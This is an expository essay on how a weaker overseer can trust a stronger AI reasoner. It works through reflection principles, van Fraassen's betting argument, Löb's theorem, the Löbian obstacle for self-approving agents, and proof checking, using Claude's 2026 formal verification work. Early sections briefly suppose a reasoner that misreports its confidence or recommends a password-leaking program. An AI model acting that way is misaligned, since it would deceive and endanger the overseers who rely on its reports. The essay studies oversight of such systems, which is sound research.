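# Reflection principles and self-trust as standards for trusting a stronger reasoner

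## The overseer's problem and the ideas needed to state it

A reflection principle is a rule that connects a reasoner's beliefs with facts about what it or another reasoner believes or can prove. Under one familiar version, a person who learns that the best forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% puts it at 70% too. A reasoner has self-trust, a related property, if learning that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 70% leads it to treat the statement as at least 70% likely now. Logicians took up such principles in the 1930s, and philosophers of probability in the 1980s, for their own purposes. AI safety researchers later used them to study when a weaker reasoner can rely on a stronger one whose work it cannot redo.

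The overseer is the weaker party, human or machine. Suppose a reasoner reports 97% confidence that a program never makes a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. A memory error is a read or write outside the program's own memory, such as copying a 300-byte name into a 256-byte space. Attackers can use such errors to take over a machine. The overseer has to decide whether to install the program, but cannot work out alone whether the claim is true.

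Claims of this sort are now routine for AI systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Testing could never settle such a claim, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

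An overseer that has a formal proof needs little trust in Claude, but it does need to trust the program that checks the proof, the model of the processor, and the translation of "no memory error" into a formula. The rest of the discussion concerns the harder case, in which a reasoner has studied the code but can offer only its 97% estimate, without a complete proof.

### What the overseer has to find out

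A reasoner can be accurate, be honest, or share the overseer's goals without doing all three. Accuracy means that claims it holds at 97% confidence, for instance, are nearly always true, and honesty means that it reports what it believes. A reasoner might have good grounds for 60% confidence in a claim but report 97%. Another might be accurate and honest about memory errors but have recommended this program because it leaks passwords in a way that involves no memory error.

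Reflection principles and self-trust bear mainly on accuracy. They concern what the overseer should believe given what the reasoner believes, so they don't detect lies about the reasoner's beliefs. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) similarly treat reliable reasoning about smarter agents and the incentives such agents may have to deceive their operators as separate problems.

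### Trusting what one cannot predict

The overseer cannot test accuracy by redoing the work. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same difficulty for a machine that designs its own successor. The machine cannot check what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that a self-improving agent must therefore reason about its successors in abstract terms.

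The principle also works as a condition on theories of trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) want results about a "trustor" and a "trustee" that still hold when the trustor cannot predict what the trustee will do. Trust then has to rest on general properties of the trustee. One intended application is a human deciding whether to trust an AI system, though they say the theorems are far from giving practical advice.

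The standard example comes from chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov, did not know what moves it would make. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and according to the article *Vingean reflection*, this gave them a justified belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Observers may even become surer of a game's final outcome as they become less sure of the program's next move, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*.

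The comparison makes the overseer's position look a little better than it is, though. A chess game ends within hours and everyone can see who won, but the program in the running example might run for years without crashing and still have processed only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

Under the Vingean principle, a weaker reasoner cannot fully predict a stronger one, but it can still check some of the stronger reasoner's results. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes to confirm a factorization they could never have found. The overseer cannot check a conclusion this way when it comes without such a certificate, as with a bare estimate of 97%. The overseer can then ask only about the source of the number: which axioms and methods the reasoner uses, how its past estimates turned out, and whether its changes of mind follow a pattern.

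### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1; the reasoner's credence that the program is safe is 0.97. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If an automatic scanner passes 80 of 100 comparable programs, and 76 of those 80 have no memory errors, then the probability that a program has no memory errors given that it passed is 0.76 / 0.80, or 0.95.

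An expectation is an average weighted by probability. Suppose installing a safe program gains the overseer 1 unit and installing an unsafe one loses 20. At a credence of 0.97 that the program is safe, the expected gain is 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37, so the overseer should install it. At 0.90, the expected gain is 0.90 − 2.00 = −1.10, so the overseer should not. The decision can therefore depend on whether the overseer accepts the 97% or lowers it by seven percentage points.

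### Theories and proofs

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for reasoning by induction. A proof in a theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by the rules. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in Peano arithmetic takes a few lines, and a simple program can check it.

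A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A theory that proved both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 ≠ 4 would be inconsistent, and by ordinary logic it would prove every statement. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The resulting theory is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

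For claims like the one about memory errors, an overseer who holds an actual proof has to trust only that the theory behind it is consistent. Suppose a theory containing basic arithmetic proved the program safe, but some input caused an error. A step-by-step record of the run on that input would give a proof in the same theory that the program is unsafe, so the theory would be inconsistent.

### Uncertainty about what is already settled

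The program's code and the machine's specification already determine whether a memory error can occur, but the overseer may have both and still not know the answer. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from logic or computation but that nobody has worked out yet. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it may come out. A person who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way about where the ball will come out, while a person who has the full blueprint but finds it too complicated to trace is logically uncertain.

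Standard probability theory cannot represent the second person, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of whatever it supposes. Given the code, such a reasoner would have to assign the safety claim probability 1 or 0, and a credence of 0.97 would count as a mistake. The assumption also leaves the reasoner nothing to take on trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that, for a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing one particular optimal policy that it can predict in advance.

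It helps here to keep logical strength apart from computing power. Logical strength is how much a reasoner's axioms can prove in principle; computing power is how much it finds in the time it has. A reasoner can be a million times faster than the overseer and use the same axioms, or weaker ones. The running example is a case where the overseer lacks only time. If the program is safe on all inputs up to the limit, then Peano arithmetic proves it, if only by listing every input and tracing every run, in a proof far too long for anyone to write down. (In practice the two are not quite independent, because stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter.)

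When there is no bound on size, a stronger theory can prove statements that a weaker one cannot prove even in principle. By Goodstein's theorem, certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, though they may first grow immensely large. The theorem can be proved in set theory but not in Peano arithmetic, so a reasoner confined to Peano arithmetic, however fast its hardware, cannot prove that a program computing these sequences always halts. This distinction between axioms and computing power will matter for Löb's theorem, because the limit it places on what a theory can prove about its own reliability depends on the axioms and remains however much computing power is available.

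### Three meanings of "reflection"

In logic, a reflection principle for a theory is the collection of statements "if this theory proves φ, then φ", one for each statement φ. It is less ambiguous to call this the soundness schema. An overseer who accepts the schema for the reasoner's theory can conclude that a program is safe from knowing that the reasoner proved it safe.

Philosophers who study credence use "Reflection", with a capital letter, for a different rule, under which someone who learns an expert's credences adopts exactly those credences. An overseer who applies this rule to the reasoner and learns that its credence in a claim is 0.97 also adopts a credence of 0.97, without needing a proof.

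Probabilistic logic assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. Probabilistic reflection requires such an assignment to be approximately correct about its own probabilities. For example, if it gives the safety claim a probability of 0.97, it should give a probability near 1 to the claim that this figure is close to 0.97. This requirement concerns only self-knowledge, so a reasoner could fully meet it and still be very bad at judging programs. "Vingean reflection" is a name for reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, not a principle.

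### Van Fraassen's argument from betting

Reflection as a rule for credences comes from "Belief and the Will", a paper that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1984. The expert in that paper is oneself at a later time. Write P for a person's present credences and Pₜ for the same person's credences at a later time t. The principle is

P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r.

I should be 70% confident of A now, on the supposition that I will be 70% confident of it tomorrow. It follows that my present credence in A should equal my expected future credence in A, which is the rougher form Briggs gives in *Distorted Reflection*.

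Van Fraassen defended the principle with a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets, offered at different times, that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. David Lewis had already used this device to show that bets can exploit anyone who plans to revise credences by a rule other than conditionalization. Conditionalization means adopting one's old conditional probabilities when new evidence comes in. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports that Paul Teller publicized Lewis's proof in 1973.

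Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance of being exactly 50% confident tomorrow that the program is safe. The analyst also thinks that, if this happens, the program is 80% likely to be safe. Reflection requires this conditional probability to be 50%, so the analyst violates it. A bookmaker now proceeds as follows.

1. Today the bookmaker sells the analyst, for $80, a bet that pays $100 if the program is safe. If tomorrow's credence turns out not to be 50%, the bet is off and the $80 goes back. At a conditional probability of 0.8 the price is fair.
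2. Also today, the bookmaker sells for $12 a bet that pays $30 if tomorrow's credence is 50%. At a probability of 0.4 this too is fair.
3. Tomorrow, if the credence is 50%, the bookmaker buys the first bet back for $50, by then a fair price.

If tomorrow's credence is 50%, the analyst loses $30 on the first bet and gains $18 on the second, for a net loss of $12. If it is anything else, the first bet is called off and the analyst loses the $12 paid for the second. The analyst is certain to lose $12, and the bookmaker can arrange this without knowing anything the analyst doesn't.

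The same bets also work against sensible people. Suppose that the analyst expects to take a drug tonight that makes people certain that every program is safe. Reflection requires the analyst to be certain now, on the supposition of being certain tomorrow, which is absurd. Similarly, an analyst who has just watched the program crash may expect to have forgotten it in a year and to be back at 50%, but has no reason to move toward 50% today. The bookmaker can still profit in both cases. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) records that David Christensen and others attacked the principle for its unpalatable consequences. Briggs explains that conditionalization rests on a betting argument of the same form, so if the argument fails for Reflection, it becomes suspect for conditionalization too.

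Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of the critics' examples resemble the case of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would temporarily take away his judgment. He also gave a more general argument that does not rely on Dutch books. The dispute has continued, and Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, comments on Michael Rescorla's work on how well the betting arguments hold up under weaker assumptions, including that people have imperfect knowledge of their own credences.

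The betting argument has a further weakness when the expert is somebody else. If two people offer different odds on the same event, a bookmaker can make a sure profit by buying bets from one and selling them to the other, yet nobody concludes that either person is irrational. An overseer who gives an event a 60% chance and a reasoner who gives it 97% are in this position. Even if the argument works for one person over time, it gives the overseer no reason to move toward the reasoner's estimate.

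A better reason comes from learning. Suppose that a person will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts and will then conditionalize on it. Given any one of the facts that would bring the person's credence in A to r, A has probability r. A therefore also has probability r given that one of those facts holds, which is what Reflection requires. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. A drug that produces certainty regardless of the facts breaks that connection. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, accordingly describes van Fraassen's principle as about learning, or favorable changes of belief in general.

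Reflection justifies the overseer in adopting the reasoner's 97% if the reasoner reached it by something like learning from the overseer's own starting point, but whether it did is a large part of what the overseer wanted to know. The derivation also covers only the learning of new facts, while the reasoner may have reached 97% by thinking longer about code that both parties can read.

An overseer would naturally first seek the strongest guarantee, a proof that everything the reasoner concludes is true. The overseer would then try narrower proofs, followed by probabilistic substitutes, such as the self-trust of algorithms called logical inductors. Next, the overseer would consider rules for deferring to another reasoner, such as Reflection and a weaker rule called Total Trust, and what to do when two stronger reasoners disagree. The overseer would then examine the reasoner's conduct, including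 whether its changes of mind are predictable, how accurate its past estimates were, and what arguments it gives. Only then would the overseer decide whether to let it act as well as advise.

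## Asking for a general proof that the reasoner is sound

The strongest assurance an overseer could want is a single proof that everything the reasoner proves is true. The overseer studies the axioms and rules of the reasoner's theory, R, and proves its soundness schema: for every statement φ, if R proves φ, then φ. After that, the overseer can accept the reasoner's theorems without reading them.

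The overseer would still have to check that the reasoner really has a proof and that it uses no axioms from outside R. The schema also covers only what the reasoner has proved, so it wouldn't help with a bare estimate of 97%. For proofs, though, it would permanently settle whether the overseer can trust the results. Martin Löb, a logician, showed in 1955 that no consistent theory like Peano arithmetic can prove that all its own results are true. An overseer who works in Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove this about a reasoner in Peano arithmetic, even though the overseer already accepts every axiom and rule the reasoner uses.

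### How a theory can describe its own proofs

Peano arithmetic is about whole numbers, but it can also express statements about proofs. Gödel showed how by assigning a code number to every formula and every proof. Checking whether a list of formulas is a proof is mechanical, and the codes turn that check into a calculation. "Some number codes a proof of φ" is then a statement of arithmetic. Here T stands for any theory that contains Peano arithmetic and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, and □φ stands for the arithmetical statement that T proves φ.

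Löb's argument needs three facts about □, called the provability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them in Löb's form, and their names here are only for convenience. An arrow means "if … then".

- Checking: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite list, and T can carry out the calculation that confirms it.
- Combining: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone with a proof of A → B and a proof of A can write one after the other and add B as the last line.
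- Nesting: T proves □A → □□A. This is the checking condition again, except that T now proves it as a general fact about its own proofs.

Checking and combining are easy to establish. Nesting takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

The argument also needs a self-referring sentence. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Löb's proof uses only this equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against reading too much into the self-reference, because the lemma guarantees only that the sentence and the claim have the same truth value.

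### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to □H, its own provability. Gödel had shown that a consistent theory cannot prove a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, but nobody knew whether T proves H. Löb answered with a general theorem:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Since T proves □H → H, it proves H. More generally, the theorem implies that T can prove □φ → φ, an instance of its soundness schema, only when it can prove φ outright, in which case the instance adds nothing. For example, Peano arithmetic does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it doesn't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true" either, even though this conditional is true.

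The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* illustrates with Santa Claus. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its "if" part, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. That conditional is C itself, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

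Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it has no formula for "true". It does have one for "provable", and the assumption □φ → φ lets T pass from "provable" to "true" for φ alone, which is enough to reproduce the paradox's argument. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". T then proves every line below.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies L.
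2. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has proved line 2, so by checking it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). By combining, if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then φ".
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). By combining again, if L is provable, and provably so, then φ is provable.
6. □L → □□L. By nesting, if L is provable, then it is provably so.
7. □L → □φ. Lines 5 and 6 together: if L is provable, then φ is provable.
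8. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
9. □L → φ. Lines 7 and 8 together: if L is provable, then φ is true.
10. L. Line 9 is exactly the statement to which L is equivalent.
11. □L. T has just proved L, so by checking it proves that L is provable.
12. φ. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines hold for every φ, true or false, and are harmless. T can derive φ from them only because line 8 lets it infer φ from the claim that φ is provable.

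### Why a theory cannot prove its own soundness

A consistent theory T cannot prove its own soundness schema. The schema has an instance for every statement, true or false, so one instance is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved that instance, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. Since T proves 0 ≠ 1, it would be inconsistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931, is the special case for 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent within T to the statement that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. If T proved that statement, it would prove 0 = 1, so no consistent T proves its own consistency. For the claim about memory errors, the overseer needs the theory only to be consistent, not fully sound, but cannot prove even that about a theory equal to its own.

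For any given number, T can prove that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but T cannot prove this for all numbers at once. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain additional "infinite" numbers after the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an infinite number satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1. Nobody could write such a proof down, but the axioms do not rule it out.

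A proof of soundness from the reasoner's own theory would be no evidence that the reasoner is sound. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. An overseer who receives such a proof should suspect that the theory is inconsistent or that it uses an unusual definition of "provable".

The logician J. Barkley Rosser devised a definition of the second kind in 1936. It counts a proof only if no proof with a smaller code number establishes the opposite. For a consistent theory, this picks out the same provable statements as the usual definition. But T can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. Since T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number would not count, which leaves only finitely many smaller code numbers to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia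 of Philosophy therefore stresses that the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how a formula expresses consistency. So the overseer has to read the statement that the reasoner proved as well as check the proof.

Trusting only proofs below some length doesn't help much either. For any one limit, T can prove that a statement with a proof under the limit is true by checking every candidate proof up to that length, but this would take the overseer far longer than reading the reasoner's proof. A shorter, general argument that covers all limits runs into a version of the same theorem, proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Roughly, suppose T proves, for every k, that a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof within a limit that grows fast enough with k. Then T proves p(k) itself for all sufficiently large k.

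### An agent that cannot approve its equal

In a 2013 manuscript, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed how the theorem affects an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. For example, if the goal is for a computer to run only safe programs, the agent installs a program only when it has a proof in T that the program is safe.

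The agent now considers handing the job to a successor that runs faster but has the same rule and the same axioms. Under its own rule, it may build the successor only if it can prove in T that every program the successor installs will be safe. The agent has the successor's source code, and the argument seems to take four lines:

1. If the successor installs a program p, then it has found a proof in T that p is safe.
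2. So if the successor installs p, then T proves that p is safe.
3. If T proves that p is safe, then p is safe.
4. So every program the successor installs is safe.

The agent can prove line 1 by inspecting the source code, and line 2 follows because if the successor has found a proof, that proof exists. Approval fails at line 3, which is the soundness schema of T applied to safety claims. Line 3 has to hold for every program, including one that T can prove unsafe. If T proved line 3 for that program, by Löb's theorem it would also prove the program safe, and T would be inconsistent.

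If a program really is safe, T may prove line 3, but only if T can prove the program safe without using line 3. The agent wanted to leave that proof to the successor, and its inability to do so is called the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises even though the agent has found no fault in the successor, whose standards are identical to its own. The agent also cannot prove that its own future installations will be safe.

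*seeking collaborators*, a call for help with research on such agents, treats the approval of successors as part of the slightly broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. The overseer faces that question about a reasoner it may not have designed. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but this does not help an overseer who insists on proof.

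### Weaker, equal and stronger theories

The overseer and the reasoner may have different axioms, and what the overseer can prove depends on whose are logically stronger. Let O be the overseer's theory and R the reasoner's, and suppose both are consistent.

If R is weaker than O, O may be able to prove that R is sound. For example, set theory proves the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic. Set theory can define truth for statements about whole numbers, which Peano arithmetic cannot. The proof then shows that every axiom of Peano arithmetic is true and that the rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, so every theorem is true.

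However, it may not be enough for O to be slightly stronger than R. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a stronger theory that can prove that proofs about memory errors are sound, but it does not prove the whole soundness schema for Peano arithmetic. The overseer also has to believe O, which assumes more than R does. A proof in set theory that Peano arithmetic is sound would do little to reassure someone who doubted Peano arithmetic.

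If R and O are equal, Löb's theorem applies directly and the overseer has no proof.

If R is stronger than O, then R proves everything that O proves. Suppose O proved R sound. O would then prove R consistent, and so would R. By Gödel's second theorem, R would be inconsistent, contrary to the supposition. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses the same argument to show that no weaker theory can prove the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped for such a proof, to secure the whole of mathematics by reasoning about proofs as finite strings of symbols.

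These results concern axioms, so they need not prevent an overseer from proving a reasoner sound when the reasoner is superior only in computing power. If a much faster reasoner works in Peano arithmetic, an overseer who accepts set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound and accept all the reasoner's theorems without reading the proofs.

An overseer who controls the reasoner could even arrange this by accepting only theorems of Peano arithmetic. The overseer would lose results such as Goodstein's theorem, but would keep every true claim about memory errors on inputs of bounded size.

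A more practical difficulty is that a language model does not usually reason from a fixed list of axioms. Unless it gives formal proofs of its conclusions, the overseer has no theory R to prove sound.

### Paradoxes for a machine that acts on proofs

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes four situations in which a machine seems to have sufficient grounds to act but its rule forbids it. The machine reasons in T and may perform a certain action once it has verified a statement A. Weaver adapts most of the cases from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

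In the case closest to oversight, the machine builds an assistant, a second machine that searches for proofs in T and sends an alert when it finds a proof of A. When the alert arrives, the first machine can conclude that T proves A, because it knows exactly how its assistant works, but it cannot conclude A. To do that, it has to fetch the proof and go through it line by line, although it already knows that every line will be correct. Weaver calls this a failure of naturalistic trust, meaning trust in another agent in the machine's environment.

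Even without an assistant, the machine can fail to trust itself in the same way. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is astronomically long. It could prove A in principle, but it can't act on the short proof alone.

The designer can solve both problems simply by changing the rule so that the statement "T proves A" permits whatever A permits. The machine can then act on the alert without proving that T is sound, because the designer has built trust in T into the rule.

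This remedy does not cover a third situation, in which the action requires a statement about all numbers, "for every n, A(n)". The machine may prove that T proves each A(n) separately and still be unable to prove the general statement. To show this, Weaver takes A(n) to be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T" and reasons inside T. If n codes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so T proves A(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So T proves that every A(n) is provable in T. But "for every n, A(n)" states that T is consistent, and T cannot prove that. A program that accepts inputs of unlimited length could raise the same problem, because a proof that each input is provably harmless need not yield a proof that all inputs are harmless.

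In the last situation, the machine proves "A, or T proves A." The action is permitted if A is true, and the amended rule also permits it if T proves A. But the machine still may not act, because it has not proved either statement on its own.

Weaver's solution is to add a notion of assertibility to the theory. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Every statement implies its own assertibility, but Weaver leaves out the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because it would bring back the contradiction. He also does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

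The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the theory never concludes that they are true. The designer then adopts the rule that "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits. This resolves all four paradoxes. For the general statement, for example, if every A(n) is assertible, then so is "for every n, A(n)".

The machine's conduct still depends on the truth of its axioms. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. Consistency alone does not give this protection. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but unsound, and Weaver shows that the enlarged version of this theory proves "0 = 1 is assertible". Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every statement becomes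 assertible and the machine may do anything. An overseer who adopted Weaver's rule would therefore need to be confident that the axioms are true before letting the machine use them.

The rule is also easier to justify for advice than for delegated action. In the assistant's case, the first machine accepts one conclusion at a time. To let another machine act on its own, the first machine has to approve in advance every judgment the other might make. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by confining the second machine to proving theorems.

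### Why mathematicians seem to escape

Human mathematicians seem untroubled by this. Most believe that Peano arithmetic is sound without having a proof of it in Peano arithmetic, and they routinely rely on published theorems whose proofs they have never read. One might object that if this is reasonable for them, it should be reasonable for a machine.

The usual reply is that their trust is an extra assumption. A mathematician who accepts Peano arithmetic and also believes it sound is in effect using a stronger theory whose axioms include the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic. This stronger theory cannot prove its own soundness schema.

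Gödel made a related point in a 1951 lecture, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* quotes. Someone who claims to see that a system's axioms are correct and believes that they contain all of mathematics contradicts himself. If he sees that the axioms are correct, he also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms. The agent in the successor example lacks the mathematician's extra assumption because its designers told it to act only on proofs in T. If they gave it the soundness schema for T as a further axiom, it could approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that shares its new axiom.

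This reply treats the mathematician as using a formal theory, and it isn't clear that people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that confusing formal provability with informal knowledge has led to claims that humans can beat formal systems at knowing theorems. But informal reasoning doesn't automatically escape Löb's argument.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) replaces "T proves" with "the agent knows" and finds that the derivation still works under four conditions. The agent must be able to reason about self-referring sentences, know whatever the logic proves, know what follows from its knowledge by simple inference, and know that it knows whatever it knows. If the logic also contains the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, then the logic implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Several standard logics of knowledge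 contain this principle and meet all four conditions once they allow self-referring sentences.

A person may avoid the contradiction because they don't always know what they know, so nesting fails. A designer could build a machine with the same limitation, but it would be worse at keeping track of its own conclusions. Its confidence in its own soundness would also still be an assumption that the overseer has to accept or reject.

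## Settling for less than a general proof

Löb's theorem rules out a proof that everything an equal or stronger reasoner proves is true, but the overseer can ask for less, most simply by demanding the proof of each claim and checking it.

### Checking one proof at a time

The core of a proof checker, the kernel, can be quite small, because checking a proof takes much less ingenuity than finding one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing suits language models because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

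Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the overseer has the proof itself and never has to infer that the claim is true from the fact that a proof exists. If the reasoner used stronger axioms than the overseer accepts, though, checking the proof shows only that the claim follows from those axioms.

By 2026, Claude had used this method to produce proofs for 123 software libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzz-tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements that a compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input up to the size limit. The work took a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

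OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is more than 30 lines per instruction, and nobody has to read them. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Anthropic notes that some had gone undetected for years. An overseer should therefore check that the version on the machine is the version the proof covers.

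With this method, the overseer learns only that the program has the properties written in the formula. The model used in these proofs leaves out threads, code loaded at runtime, and hardware faults. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the no-crash statement. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software", because software can check the proof, but a person still has to review the definitions and models. Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the overseer must still trust much else. For a similar project on a RISC-V machine, the Ethereum Foundation lists the processor specification, the tools that translate it into the proof assistant's language, the theorem statements and the axioms.

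Checking that a proof establishes the intended statement is easier for famous theorems. When Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Anthropic used a comparator, a program that checks a proved statement against a trusted version, to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a large public library of formal mathematics. There is no trusted version of a claim like "this library is safe to install". In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck.

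People can test a specification even though they cannot prove that it captures what they meant. The Anthropic project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of the language. According to OpenNET, the interpreter gave the same result as the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

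Many claims come with no certificate. The reasoner may not have found a proof, as with the OSS-Fuzz targets on which Claude failed, or there may be no formula to prove. Keles gives the example of a user interface, which has no single notion of correctness. A forecast that attackers will target a program next year has no formula to prove either. Good but incomplete reasons for the 97% estimate also don't yield a certificate, because a checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense.

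### Chains of theories

An agent that has to approve a successor before the successor has proved anything needs a general guarantee, because there are no proofs yet to check one by one. A theory can give such a guarantee for a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁. Three machines, one reasoning in each theory, form a chain in which each machine installs a program only after proving it safe.

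1. Machine A reasons in T₂. It can approve machine B, which reasons in T₁, because T₂ has an axiom saying that if T₁ proves a program safe, the program is safe.
2. Machine B can approve machine C, which reasons in T₀, for the same reason.
3. Machine C cannot approve another machine that reasons in T₀. It can only install programs whose proofs it has in hand.

Starting at T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred handovers instead of two. Starting at an infinite level would still allow only finitely many, because each successor must be at a lower level than the last, and any descending sequence of levels is finite.

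The later machines can also prove fewer theorems. In its fuller form, the soundness schema covers every case of a statement about numbers: for every n, if T₀ proves A(n), then A(n). With that form, T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem, because Peano arithmetic can prove that it has a proof of the theorem for each starting number. Machine B can therefore prove a theorem that machine C cannot.

An overseer judging a single reasoner needs only one link of such a chain. But each link runs from stronger axioms to weaker ones, so if the overseer's reasoners keep adopting stronger axioms, the overseer would have to adopt still stronger ones each time.

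Running the chain upward fails if all the theories have the same form. Suppose each theory in an endless sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … contains the soundness schema for the next. Raising every index by one then turns any proof in U₀ that a program is safe into a proof in U₁, and U₀ can prove this fact. Since U₀ also contains the soundness schema for U₁, it can prove its own soundness schema for safety claims. By Löb's theorem, U₀ is therefore inconsistent.

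Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 manuscript describes a repair in which the schema in Uₙ applies only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A calculation can check this condition for any particular n, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it for all n at once, so raising the indices no longer works. If set theory is consistent, the repaired theories are consistent too, and each can approve the next without end.

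They are not sound, though. U₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. So it proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. An overseer could accept this for claims about memory errors, where consistency is enough. It is not enough for claims that something will eventually happen, because U₀ also proves that a program searching for a contradiction in set theory will eventually find one.

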